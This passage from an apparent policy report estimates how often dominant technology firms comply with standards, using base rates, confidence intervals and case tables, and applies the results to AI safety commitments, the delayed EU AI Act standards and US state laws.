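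Some of these verdicts are close calls. Meta's response to the EU code counts as a fork because Meta has its own safety framework and must still meet the same law in its own way, but "ignores" would also be defensible. The companies that signed the whole code are rated as only partial compliance because their frameworks often lack measurable thresholds and independent audits, even after updates for the European deadlines. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, may know more, since signatories send it their frameworks.

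The Paris Call verdicts are the least certain, because the declaration is a month old and companies can still sign it. Anthropic is missing from the MCP row because it designed the protocol.

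## Counting the cases: an estimate and its limits

The histories of browsers, privacy signals, phone chargers, messaging and security disclosure contain 25 dated verdicts on how a dominant firm treated a consensus standard, which give a rough base rate. There seems to be no published count to compare it with. *Standards adoption* (van de Kaa, 2023) reviews research on why firms adopt standards. Its search found 121 papers, only 22 of them usable, and it draws 18 factors from those papers, including switching costs, firm size and pressure from regulators or customers. These factors help explain why a firm adopts a standard, but they do not show how often the largest firms do.

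### The cases

Each row below pairs one firm with one standard and shows whether the firm followed it on the date it had agreed to, or five years after publication if it had agreed to no date. The enforcement column has three values. "Law" means the firm had a legal duty to deliver the standard's function. "Outsiders" means people outside the firm regularly test it and publish the results, or will publish them if it fails. "None" covers everything else, including complaints that had little effect on the firm. AOL is marked "none" because the regulator's condition on its merger held back only a future video product.

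| Firm and standard | Judged | Type | Enforcement | Outcome | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first CSS specification (Internet Explorer) | Dec 2001 | Interoperability | None | Complies in part | Closed most gaps in 2006 |
| Microsoft, HTML 4 | Dec 2002 | Interoperability | None | Complies in part | Closed most gaps by 2009 |
| Microsoft, second CSS specification | May 2003 | Interoperability | None | Complies in part | Supported the corrected edition in 2009 |
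| Microsoft, strict XHTML 1.0 | Jan 2005 | Interoperability | None | Ignores | Supported it in 2011 |
| Google, HTTP/2 | May 2020 | Interoperability | None | Complies | Had removed SPDY in 2016 |
| Google, Token Binding | Oct 2023 | Interoperability | None | Ignores | Proposed a replacement in 2024 |
| Google, QUIC | May 2026 | Interoperability | None | Complies | Had retired its own version |
| Google, Interop 2025 | Dec 2025 | Interoperability | Outsiders | Complies | Scored 98% in September 2026 |
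| Apple, Interop 2025 | Dec 2025 | Interoperability | Outsiders | Complies | Scored 92% in September 2026 |
| Microsoft, third-party cookie rule | Feb 2002 | Conduct | None | Complies in part | IETF dropped the rule in 2011 |
| Microsoft, P3P | Apr 2007 | Conduct | None | Complies in part | Added a stricter check, off by default |
| Google, Do Not Track | Nov 2012 | Conduct | None | Stalls | Never complied |
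| Microsoft, Do Not Track | Nov 2012 | Conduct | None | Stalls | Never complied |
| Apple, 2009 charger memorandum | Dec 2011 | Interoperability | None | Complies in part | Launched Lightning in 2012 |
| Samsung, 2009 charger memorandum | Dec 2011 | Interoperability | None | Complies | Later moved to USB-C |
| Apple, USB-C without a mandate | Aug 2019 | Interoperability | None | Forks | Changed new iPhones in 2023 |
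| Samsung, USB-C without a mandate | Aug 2019 | Interoperability | None | Complies in part | Changed its cheapest phones last |
| Apple, 2022 charger directive | Dec 2024 | Interoperability | Law | Complies | Had changed new iPhones 15 months early |
| AOL, IETF messaging standard | July 2001 | Interoperability | None | Stalls | Closed its messenger in 2017 |
| Google, XMPP | Oct 2009 | Interoperability | None | Complies in part | Cut off other servers by 2017 |
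| Google, RCS | Nov 2021 | Interoperability | None | Complies in part | Turned it on for everyone in 2023 |
| Apple, RCS | Nov 2021 | Interoperability | None | Forks | Added it in 2024 |
| Apple, ISO/IEC 29147 on vulnerability reports | Feb 2019 | Conduct | Outsiders | Complies | Did so before the standard existed |
| Google, ISO/IEC 29147 | Feb 2019 | Conduct | Outsiders | Complies | Did so before the standard existed |
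| Microsoft, ISO/IEC 29147 | Feb 2019 | Conduct | Outsiders | Complies | Did so before the standard existed |
| Amazon, Seoul commitments | Feb 2025 | Conduct | None | Complies in part | Signed the EU code |
| Anthropic, Seoul commitments | Feb 2025 | Conduct | None | Complies in part | Dropped its unilateral pause in 2026 |
| Google, Seoul commitments | Feb 2025 | Conduct | None | Complies in part | Weakened its pause commitments |
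| Meta, Seoul commitments | Feb 2025 | Conduct | None | Complies in part | Weakened its framework |
| Microsoft, Seoul commitments | Feb 2025 | Conduct | None | Complies in part | Signed the EU code |
| OpenAI, Seoul commitments | Feb 2025 | Conduct | None | Complies in part | May now adjust to competitors |
| xAI, Seoul commitments | Feb 2025 | Conduct | None | Stalls | Published a framework later in 2025 |
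| Mistral, Seoul commitments | Feb 2025 | Conduct | None | Stalls | Still had none in 2026 |

The base rate estimate uses 25 rows and leaves out the eight Seoul rows, which are added as new evidence at the end of this section.

Several well-known cases are missing because they fail one of the rules for a verdict:

| Case | Apparent outcome | Why it is not in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Mozilla and Opera, the WHATWG split | Forks | None was dominant, and the W3C never published XHTML 2 as a standard |
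| Google, SPDY | Forks | The older HTTP standard reached its five-year date before Chrome existed |
| Microsoft, Java | Forks | Java belonged to Sun |
| Google, Meta and Microsoft, Global Privacy Control | Disputed | The W3C specification is too recent |
| Meta, Digital Markets Act | Complies in part | Other services connect through an interface that Meta designed |
| Microsoft, Project Zero's 90-day deadline | Complies | Google set the rule alone |
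| Phone makers, the 2018 charger offer | None | The terms already fitted what each firm sold |

The facts are too thin to count other pairs: Netscape and the cookie rule, Google and Facebook on P3P before 2007, Yahoo and AOL on Do Not Track, Samsung on RCS and the 2022 directive, and individual firms on IPv6. Robots.txt, security.txt, JPEG XL, the C2PA labels, ISO/IEC 42001 and most AI pledges have not yet reached their assessment dates.

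### The estimate

Dominant firms complied in full in 9 of the 25 cases, or 36 per cent. With so few cases, the share could easily have come out higher or lower by chance, so it needs an interval. The Wilson interval for *x* compliances in *n* cases, where *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 9 of 25, this gives (0.437 ± 0.203) / 1.154, or 20 to 55 per cent.

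Most textbooks give a simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that it is unreliable even for fairly large samples. With 40 cases and a true rate of 50 per cent, a 95 per cent interval calculated this way contains the true rate only 91.9 per cent of the time. The formula also fails if every case has the same result, because the interval then has no width. For 40 cases or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a close alternative, the Jeffreys interval. For 9 of 25, the Jeffreys interval also runs from about 20 to 55 per cent.

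| Outcome | Cases | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 9 | 36% | 20 to 55% |
| Complies in part | 9 | 36% | 20 to 55% |
| Stalls | 3 | 12% | 4 to 30% |
| Forks | 2 | 8% | 2 to 25% |
| Ignores | 2 | 8% | 2 to 25% |

Firms implemented at least part of the standard in 18 of the 25 cases. They forked or ignored it much less often than they partly implemented it. Counting partial implementation as adoption would therefore give an adoption rate of 72 per cent.

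### Type and enforcement

Economic theory predicts that firms will follow interoperability standards more often than conduct standards unless someone outside applies pressure. At first sight the record points the other way:

| Group | Full compliance | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interoperability | 6 of 18 | 33% | 16 to 56% |
| Conduct | 3 of 7 | 43% | 16 to 75% |
| No enforcement | 3 of 19 | 16% | 6 to 38% |
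| Outsiders | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57 to 100% |
| Law | 1 of 1 | 100% | 21 to 100% |

All three cases of compliance with a conduct standard involve ISO/IEC 29147, which described what the firms were already doing. Without enforcement, firms complied with none of the 4 conduct standards and 3 of the 15 interoperability standards. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the numbers are far too small to confirm it. If the true compliance rate were 20 per cent for both kinds, firms would still comply with none of the 4 conduct standards 41 per cent of the time.

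The gap between enforced and unenforced rows looks much more solid. If the nine compliances had fallen at random among the 25 rows, all six enforced rows would have been compliant about once in 2,100 tries. Selection is a better explanation than chance. The browser makers chose the Interop 2025 features themselves and accepted only those that none of them opposed. The Interop rows and the three ISO/IEC 29147 rows make up all five cases under "outsiders". Only Apple's response to the charger directive shows a firm doing under enforcement what it had declined to do without it.

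Van de Kaa's review offers better support. It separates the factors that studies merely discuss from those they found statistically significant. Coercive pressure, from a regulator or a powerful customer, was significant in nine studies, five of compatibility standards and four of quality standards. No other factor was significant in more than four. A count of significant results doesn't show how large the effect is, and studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

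In three studies covered by the same review, firm size was significant and larger firms were more likely to adopt, which complicates the idea that size makes firms resist. But those studies mostly compare ordinary firms of different sizes, and a large exporter choosing an accounting standard has very little in common with a company whose refusal can make a standard fail. The studies do suggest that resources help, which may be why the largest AI developers published frameworks while several smaller ones did not.

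### How far the estimate moves

Many of the verdicts involved judgement, so the table below changes one choice at a time and recalculates the share.

| Change | Full compliance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Upgrade four near misses | 13 of 25 | 52% |
| Downgrade the five weakest compliances | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| Leave out Microsoft | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| Leave out Google | 5 of 17 | 29% |
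| Leave out Apple | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| Leave out Samsung | 8 of 23 | 35% |
| Leave out AOL | 9 of 24 | 38% |
| Give each standard equal weight | 5.5 of 18 | 31% |
| Judge after ten years instead of five | 12 of 23 | 52% |
| Add Java, SPDY, the Digital Markets Act and the 90-day deadline | 10 of 29 | 34% |
| Leave out compliances with a firm's own design or existing practice | 4 of 20 | 20% |

The near misses are Microsoft on the first CSS specification, Apple on the 2009 memorandum, Samsung on USB-C and Google on XMPP. Apple's is the most disputed, since European Commission officials said the adaptor was enough. The weakest cases of compliance are the two Interop rows, where the browsers passed about 99 per cent of the tests, and the three ISO/IEC 29147 rows, where outsiders can see only part of what the standard covers. Other disputes, such as whether Apple forked or ignored RCS, do not affect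 the share of full compliance.

Leaving out Microsoft changes the compliance rate more than leaving out any other firm. Microsoft complied in 1 of its 8 cases, most of them from the years when Internet Explorer had little competition, while Google complied in 4 of 8. Without Microsoft, the rate rises to 47 per cent, still well inside the original interval.

The ten-year test reclassifies four cases as compliant: Microsoft on the first CSS specification, Samsung on USB-C, and both Google and Apple on RCS. It also excludes QUIC and Token Binding, which are too recent. The 52 per cent figure is slightly too high, because Microsoft had closed most but not all of its CSS gaps within ten years. Compliance can also weaken over time, as when Google went from partial compliance with XMPP in 2009 to a fork by 2014.

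The last row of the table is the most relevant to how often a dominant firm changes its products to follow a standard it did not already favour. It excludes five cases, because Google designed the protocols on which HTTP/2 and QUIC are based, and three firms already followed the practices in ISO/IEC 29147. Without those cases the rate is 20 per cent, with an interval of 8 to 42 per cent.

### Rows that are not independent

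The interval formula assumes that the cases are independent, but the 25 cases come from only five firms, and 22 of them come from three. For example, Google had the same main source of income and some of the same habits when it made its decisions on Do Not Track and RCS.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each group has *m* members, and ρ measures how alike a group's members are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical), then *n* cases are worth about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Each firm here has five rows on average. If ρ is 0.2, the 25 rows are worth about 14, and the interval widens from 20–55 to 17–61 per cent. Nobody knows the value of ρ for technology firms, so these figures only illustrate how large the problem could be.

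Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, faced the same problem with AI developers' safety frameworks, where many changes come from the same few companies. Zhu ran the main test on pairs of successive documents, because a test on individual changes would have overstated the precision. Zhu also recalculated the results with one company left out at a time.

But Zhu's intervals have a clearer meaning than the ones here. That study tried to collect every public version of every framework, so its figures describe a whole population and its intervals describe the process that produced it. The 25 cases here are disputes and successes that left enough public evidence to judge, not a whole population or a random sample. A 95 per cent interval accounts for chance in random sampling, but not for how the cases were selected.

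### Famous cases and the 60 per cent figure

Routine compliance is rarely documented. A laptop maker may implement hundreds of standards without any news coverage, while one refusal can produce a lawsuit and several books. A list of well-documented cases therefore overrepresents disputes.

The record has 9 full compliances and 16 other outcomes. If a standard that a firm resisted was five times as likely to make the list as one it followed quietly, the true ratio would be 45 to 16, and the rate of full compliance across all standards would be about 74 per cent. If it was three times as likely, the rate would be about 63 per cent. These multipliers are guesses, but it is hard to believe that both kinds of standard were equally likely to be listed.

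The selection of cases also hides some resistance. Cargill's *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, which draws on experience on standards committees, lists six ways that standards fail. Three of them occur before publication, when the effort never starts, the group deadlocks, or the specification grows until it misses its market. AOL's is the only row in the table that records a failure at this stage. If a dominant firm quietly killed a draft, there is no published standard to list. Cargill also cites research by Tineke Egyedi, who concluded that firms whose products are already the de facto standard have little incentive to standardise them formally. Their refusals to do so are also missing from the table.

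The 36 per cent rate is lower than the 60 per cent success rate that Guérin found in a random sample of internet standards, but most of the gap seems to come from a difference in what was measured. Guérin looked at whether a standard's target audience had ever widely adopted it, while the 25 cases were judged on whether a particular firm shipped the whole standard by a particular date.

By Guérin's test of whether a standard came into wide use, 11 of the 18 standards in the table succeeded, or 61 per cent. They include HTML 4, both CSS specifications and RCS, which Apple adopted years late. The seven failures are strict XHTML, Token Binding, the cookie rule, P3P, Do Not Track, the messaging standard of AOL's day and XMPP. The match with Guérin's figure is partly luck, since XMPP and ISO/IEC 29147 could each be counted as a success or a failure, and a list of famous cases overrepresents both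 successes and disputes. Still, the two figures are compatible, because a standard can succeed eventually even if the firms with the most users were late, incomplete or unwilling when it first mattered.

### Which past cases resemble an AI safety standard?

Reference class forecasting starts from a base rate. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2013) describes how forecasters move their best guess towards the average of the class and widen their range of uncertainty to match that of the class.

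Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who helped develop it. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum, whose members guessed they would finish in about two years. One of them knew of similar teams and admitted, when asked, that many had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Its members had all been thinking about the details of their own project and had not used the record of the other teams.

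Choosing the reference class is the hard part, because the most similar cases are usually the fewest. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) quotes Lovallo and Kahneman's remark that choosing well "involves both art and science". Three classes are serious candidates for AI safety standards.

**Ordinary technical standards.** One argument for using this class is that it includes hundreds of randomly sampled internet standards, far more cases than any other class. Much of what standards bodies write about AI is also routine, such as vocabulary, document formats and ways of reporting test results, and firms have little reason to dispute it. AI companies adopted the Model Context Protocol within months of its release.

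But that protocol gave each company access to more tools, while a safety test gives it no comparable benefit. Even useful AI formats do not always catch on quickly. *Packaged, But Not Portable* (2026) measured how many bundles of add-ons for AI agents conformed to a specification published in July 2026. The share was 3.2 per cent for bundles in repositories created before publication and 19.9 per cent for those created afterwards. Among repositories updated in the last 30 days of the study, it was 10.4 per cent. These early figures cover many developers instead of a few dominant firms, but they suggest that standards may take many years to reach 60 per cent.

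A conduct standard for AI might require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities and hold it back if it fails. Like the cookie rule and Do Not Track, this restricts the company to benefit other people. Firms have the same incentives in these cases and usually respond the same way, by supporting the idea and delivering part of it.

The estimate is weak because the class has only seven cases, and four of them concern privacy rules, which threatened the main income of the advertising companies involved. Safety rules may be closer to a company's own interest. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents at chemical plants, which hurt the firms themselves, but not routine pollution, which hurt the neighbours. An AI company would also suffer if its model caused a disaster, so it might find a safety rule that prevents one easier to accept than a privacy rule that costs it money every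 day.

On one view, past rates of compliance are a misleading guide to AI safety standards because they come from cases where somebody could check. Anyone can test whether a browser draws a box at the right width. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is safe, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company ran its promised evaluations properly. ISO/IEC 30111, on how firms handle security flaws internally, is missing from the table because outsiders cannot verify compliance with it. A table like this will always undercount such standards.

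The objection to treating AI safety standards as a special case is that every planner thinks their own project is special, as Kahneman's team did. Other industries have had rules that outsiders found hard to check, and P3P let websites declare privacy practices that no browser could confirm. Those cases ended in symbolic compliance more often than in open refusal. Difficulty of verification is therefore a weak reason to discard the older record, though it seems a reason to expect more partial compliance than usual and to trust reports of full compliance less.

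The most useful comparison is probably with standards that cost the firm something and that nobody enforces. The 19 unenforced cases come closest, and 16 per cent of them show full compliance. That rate may be a little high for a voluntary safety standard, because the cases include interoperability standards, which firms have more reason to follow. On the other hand, famous fights are overrepresented, which biases the rate downward, but less than it would for standards in general, because an AI safety standard with real costs is likely to be contested too.

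### What the AI companies' own record adds

The eight Seoul rows can now be added to the estimate. Brown and colleagues give the standard rule for combining an earlier estimate with new cases. The earlier estimate is a Beta distribution with two numbers, which work like counts of past successes and failures. After *x* successes in *n* new cases, a forecaster adds *x* to the first number and *n* − *x* to the second. The new estimate is the first number divided by the sum of the two. The same method works with five outcomes, each with its own number.

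The 19 older cases concern browsers, chargers and messages, so it would be too confident to treat them as 19 observations of AI safety. If they are worth 5, split in the same proportions as the 19, then 0.79 are full compliance, 2.37 are partial compliance, and the rest are other outcomes. The eight Seoul rows are also worth less than eight, because the companies signed the same text in the same year and had similar reasons to sign. If they are worth 2, of which 1.5 are partial compliance and 0.5 is stalling, full compliance is 0.79 out of 7, or 11 per cent.

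| Outcome | 19 unenforced older cases | Adding Seoul as two cases | Adding Seoul as eight cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 16% | 11% | 6% |
| Complies in part | 47% | 55% | 64% |
| Stalls | 16% | 18% | 21% |
| Forks | 11% | 8% | 4% |
| Ignores | 11% | 8% | 4% |

Giving the older cases their full weight of 19 puts full compliance at 14 per cent if Seoul counts as two cases and 11 per cent if it counts as eight. Using the whole record instead, where the rate is 36 per cent, and giving it a weight of 5 produces 26 and 14 per cent respectively. For a voluntary AI safety standard with real costs, a reasonable estimate of a given large developer's chance of complying fully by the due date is about one in ten, and anything from one in twenty to one in four is defensible. Partial compliance is by far the most likely result under all of these choices.

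xAI and Mistral have too few users to be dominant in the strict sense. Removing them would take away the two stalls but would leave full compliance at zero.

The provisional verdicts on other AI commitments show a similar pattern. If all of them stood, companies would have complied in full in 1 of 34 pairings with a conduct standard, counting the Seoul rows and the C2PA labels. That one is Anthropic's certificate for AI management. Companies would also have complied in both pairings with the Model Context Protocol. Wang and colleagues likewise found that none of 16 companies earned full marks on the White House commitments, although the scores depend on what each company chose to publish. Adding all of these to the total would be a mistake, because the same few companies recur and the promises overlap.

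Verdicts on AI commitments may also get worse with time. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64 per cent of the material changes. They left out 70 per cent of the weakened commitments and 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. An AI system from the Claude family did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But they suggest that anyone relying on the companies' announcements would think the commitments firmer than they are.

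None of this shows how often dominant firms follow standards backed by law. The table has only one such case, Apple and the charger directive. The closest excluded case, Meta and the Digital Markets Act, ended in partial compliance, and two cases are too few to calculate a percentage.

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. If all six do, and their successes count as two cases, as the Seoul rows do, the estimate of full compliance with voluntary standards would rise from 11 to 31 per cent. That would be a large jump for a promise that is easy to keep and check, so a forecaster would have good reason to give these cases less weight when predicting compliance with a standard on what the auditors find.

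## What the record implies for the bodies writing AI safety standards

The groups now writing AI safety standards differ most in what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Body | Position in December 2026 | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, the AI committee of CEN and CENELEC | One standard has legal effect, and the rest are in drafting | The company must prove in another way that it meets the EU's AI Act |
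| SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and the IEC | Has published ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards | Some business customers may go elsewhere |
| NIST, the US government's measurement institute, and its AI centre, CAISI | A voluntary risk framework from 2023, and tests of models by agreement with developers | No direct penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum and similar company groups | Practices shared among members | No direct penalty |

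SC 42 mostly writes standards on how organisations manage AI, and in 2025 it added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that audit those organisations. The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that develop advanced models, so its documents would not meet the US government's criteria for consensus standards. Of these bodies, only JTC 21 writes standards that help companies comply with a binding law, and it is years behind schedule.

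### Europe's late standards

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that companies could follow to meet those duties. It asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and gave the two bodies until April 2025.

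In 2024 JTC 21 declined to write two of the main standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and the IEC. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) attributes this to "the specificities of the European context". The Commission also found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. JTC 21 therefore had less existing text to borrow.

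By April 2025 the target was August 2025, and the standards bodies told Kroet, in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, that they would miss that deadline too. The Commission formally extended the deadline to August 2025 only in June of that year, according to *AI Act*, a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. The committee's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) give the new deadline as August 2026.

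In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish them. The working groups would then give final comments on each draft, and the public and national bodies could comment in a stage called the Enquiry. If the Enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the usual formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

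Several committee members warned that the change would undermine consensus and could have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note from the law firm CMS. The six drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which agreement was hardest. Leaving comments for a second version has a real drawback, because companies will by then have built their procedures around the first. But the PHP security team's long search for consensus left a critical flaw unfixed, and an imperfect standard may be better than none when a legal deadline is close.

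### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that "a few large companies" dominated the work, and that the public should know who drafts harmonised standards because they count as part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and release the committee's minutes.

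The group had already asked the European Commission for the affiliations and for one working group's minutes. The Commission confirmed to the Ombudsman that the department responsible had said it held neither. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 without voting or drafting, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content.

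The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the point in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2024 that the public interest required disclosure of finished harmonised standards, but it had not decided whether minutes or lists of participants must also be disclosed. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews standards properly before approving them, and encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

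### The postponed duties

By then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) had postponed the high-risk duties. Its recitals cite both the late standards and the late creation of national authorities as reasons.

| | Original date | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Standards in all ten areas | April 2025 | One standard by October 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
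| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity among the standards still being drafted. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several may not arrive until April 2027, which would leave companies about eight months to apply them. Unless a batch of standards appears in the last weeks of 2026, the October 2025 measures will have missed their target.

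None of these standards was written for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for such models. Their developers have only the code of practice, and signing it does not give them a presumption that they comply with the law.

### Why the work is late

Theory gives some reason to suspect that companies stalled. Simcoe found that IETF standards took longer as commercial participation rose, and a firm that cannot stop a standard may join its committee to delay it. Companies also benefited from delay here, since the late standards helped postpone the first high-risk duties by 16 months.

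But nobody has produced direct evidence of stalling, and the committee's secrecy makes it hard to look for. Simcoe could measure commercial participation in the IETF because its discussion lists are open, but nobody can repeat the study on JTC 21 while affiliations and minutes stay private. Companies' interests also differ. A firm that must comply by a fixed date benefits from a standard, because without one it has to work out for itself what the law requires. Small firms, which are badly placed to hold up a committee of this size, also wanted more time. DIGITAL SME's *Joint Letter* asked the Commission to delay enforcement because the standards would not be ready.

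The size of the task probably explains more. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated disputes over working methods and participation rules. According to the committee's slides, many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. Smith also mentions that the standards bodies had limited resources and that existing international work did not cover some of the Act's requirements.

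The timetable was also unrealistic. EN 18286 came out 38 months after the Commission's request. The median internet standard published in 2020 also took about 38 months, and the ITU puts the usual range for a traditional body at 18 to 36. Europe's first AI standard was therefore only a little slower than normal, but the Commission had asked for standards in ten areas within 23 months. Work on the risk management standard has gone more slowly. *AI Risk Management*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards institute, lists April 2024 as the start of that work. The German public could not comment on the draft until September 2026, 29 months later.

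The law may have slowed the committee. Nottingham argues that compulsory adoption raises the stakes of every drafting decision. The duties behind a harmonised standard are compulsory, so each clause affects the cost of selling in Europe.

There is less evidence that the technology changed too fast for the drafters. Neither the committee's slides nor Smith gives this as a reason, and EN 18286 describes a company's procedures, which a new model does not make obsolete. Rapid change could matter much more for a standard that names particular tests. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one before the Act passed.

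### What drafters can control

A requirement should start on a fixed date, whether or not the drafting is finished. Apple moved its phones to USB-C only after a law set a deadline. The Commission first planned to postpone the high-risk duties until it confirmed that enough support was available, including standards. Slides published by the Council of the EU show that the plan had a fixed date only as a backstop, so anyone able to slow the drafting could have delayed the duties until then. The final regulation has only fixed dates, but legislators have already moved them once, and companies may expect them to do so again.

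Loose wording in the 2009 charger agreement let Apple keep its own port, and the draft European standard on risk management leaves similar room. According to DIN's summary, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider with lax criteria could therefore comply with the wording without fulfilling the standard's purpose. The omission is understandable, because the standard has to cover many kinds of system and no single level would suit them all.

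A narrower standard could be much firmer. If it only told developers to "assess" whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, one staff meeting might satisfy it. A stricter text would name the test, require developers to run it on the version customers will use, set the score that triggers extra safeguards, and require developers to publish the result before release. Outsiders could then see at once whether a result existed, and a tester with access could repeat the test.

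**Money for outside measurement.** Browser makers fixed many differences between their browsers after shared tests exposed them, and Project Zero can press software vendors because its researchers don't need the vendors' money. Europe has paid for people to help draft standards. The European Commission says its StandICT programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 standards experts, or roughly €7,800 each. This funding widens participation but doesn't measure what companies do after a standard is published.

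Government centres such as CAISI have the skills to run tests but depend on developers agreeing to take part. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the testers, much as American nuclear operators jointly pay for INPO. This would improve on the present arrangement, in which OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay the people who test their models.

A large developer has about a one in ten chance of complying fully and on time with a costly voluntary standard, so drafters should decide which parts matter most if companies follow only some of them. They could put those parts in a short core and require each company to list the clauses it does not follow. They could also require a public list of changes to each safety framework, since Zhu found that companies' own accounts of these changes omit most of the material ones.

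### The unused fallback

The AI Act anticipated late standards. The European Commission's *Article 41* lets the Commission write its own requirements, called common specifications, if two conditions hold:

- The Commission has requested a standard, and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or given too little attention to fundamental rights.
- No harmonised standard on the subject has appeared in the Official Journal, and none is likely to within a reasonable period.

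Companies that follow common specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a harmonised standard. A company that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once a harmonised standard covers the same requirements, the Commission has to repeal the common specifications.

By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline, but the Commission was not considering common specifications. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, reports that officials told lawmakers they lacked the time and resources to write them. CADE says the Commission planned non-binding guidelines instead. So the threat to replace the committee's work put little pressure on it. Project Zero can carry out its threat in minutes by publishing a report it has already written. To do the same, the Commission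 would need to have its own drafts ready before a deadline passes, which means paying for work it may never use.

That could still be worth the money. *Common Specifications*, from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), notes that companies without a harmonised standard often face costly third-party assessments. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum before using the fallback. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the forum held only its second meeting in November 2026, when it elected its chairs and adopted its rules.

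Until the Commission requests a standard for general-purpose models, which include the most capable AI systems, it cannot fall back on common specifications, however badly the code of practice works. A request with a deadline would at least begin the process that could make that fallback available.

### Three state laws

Three US states have passed laws on the safety practices of large AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises all three, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audits under the Illinois law.

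| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws make part of the Seoul commitments legally binding. Several companies that signed in Seoul never published a framework, and a large developer covered by one of these laws would now risk a penalty for failing to publish one. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they take account of national and international standards. A consensus standard on testing would therefore have some legal effect in California as soon as it came out, because developers would have to explain how they had used it.

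New York's penalties look small. Its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a developer's revenue. In the video-calling example, the safety rule cost $20 million a year, so a company that cared only about money would pay the fine even if it were certain to be caught. By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of 2.5 per cent of turnover. A developer can also lose business customers when a violation is published, which may matter more to it than the fine.

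The Illinois audits could add the outside checking that voluntary frameworks lack, depending on what the auditors examine. Audits that checked only management systems made no measurable difference to Responsible Care. Auditors would be much better able to find a breach if they could rerun a developer's safety tests and compare the results with what it published.

### Agreements between rivals

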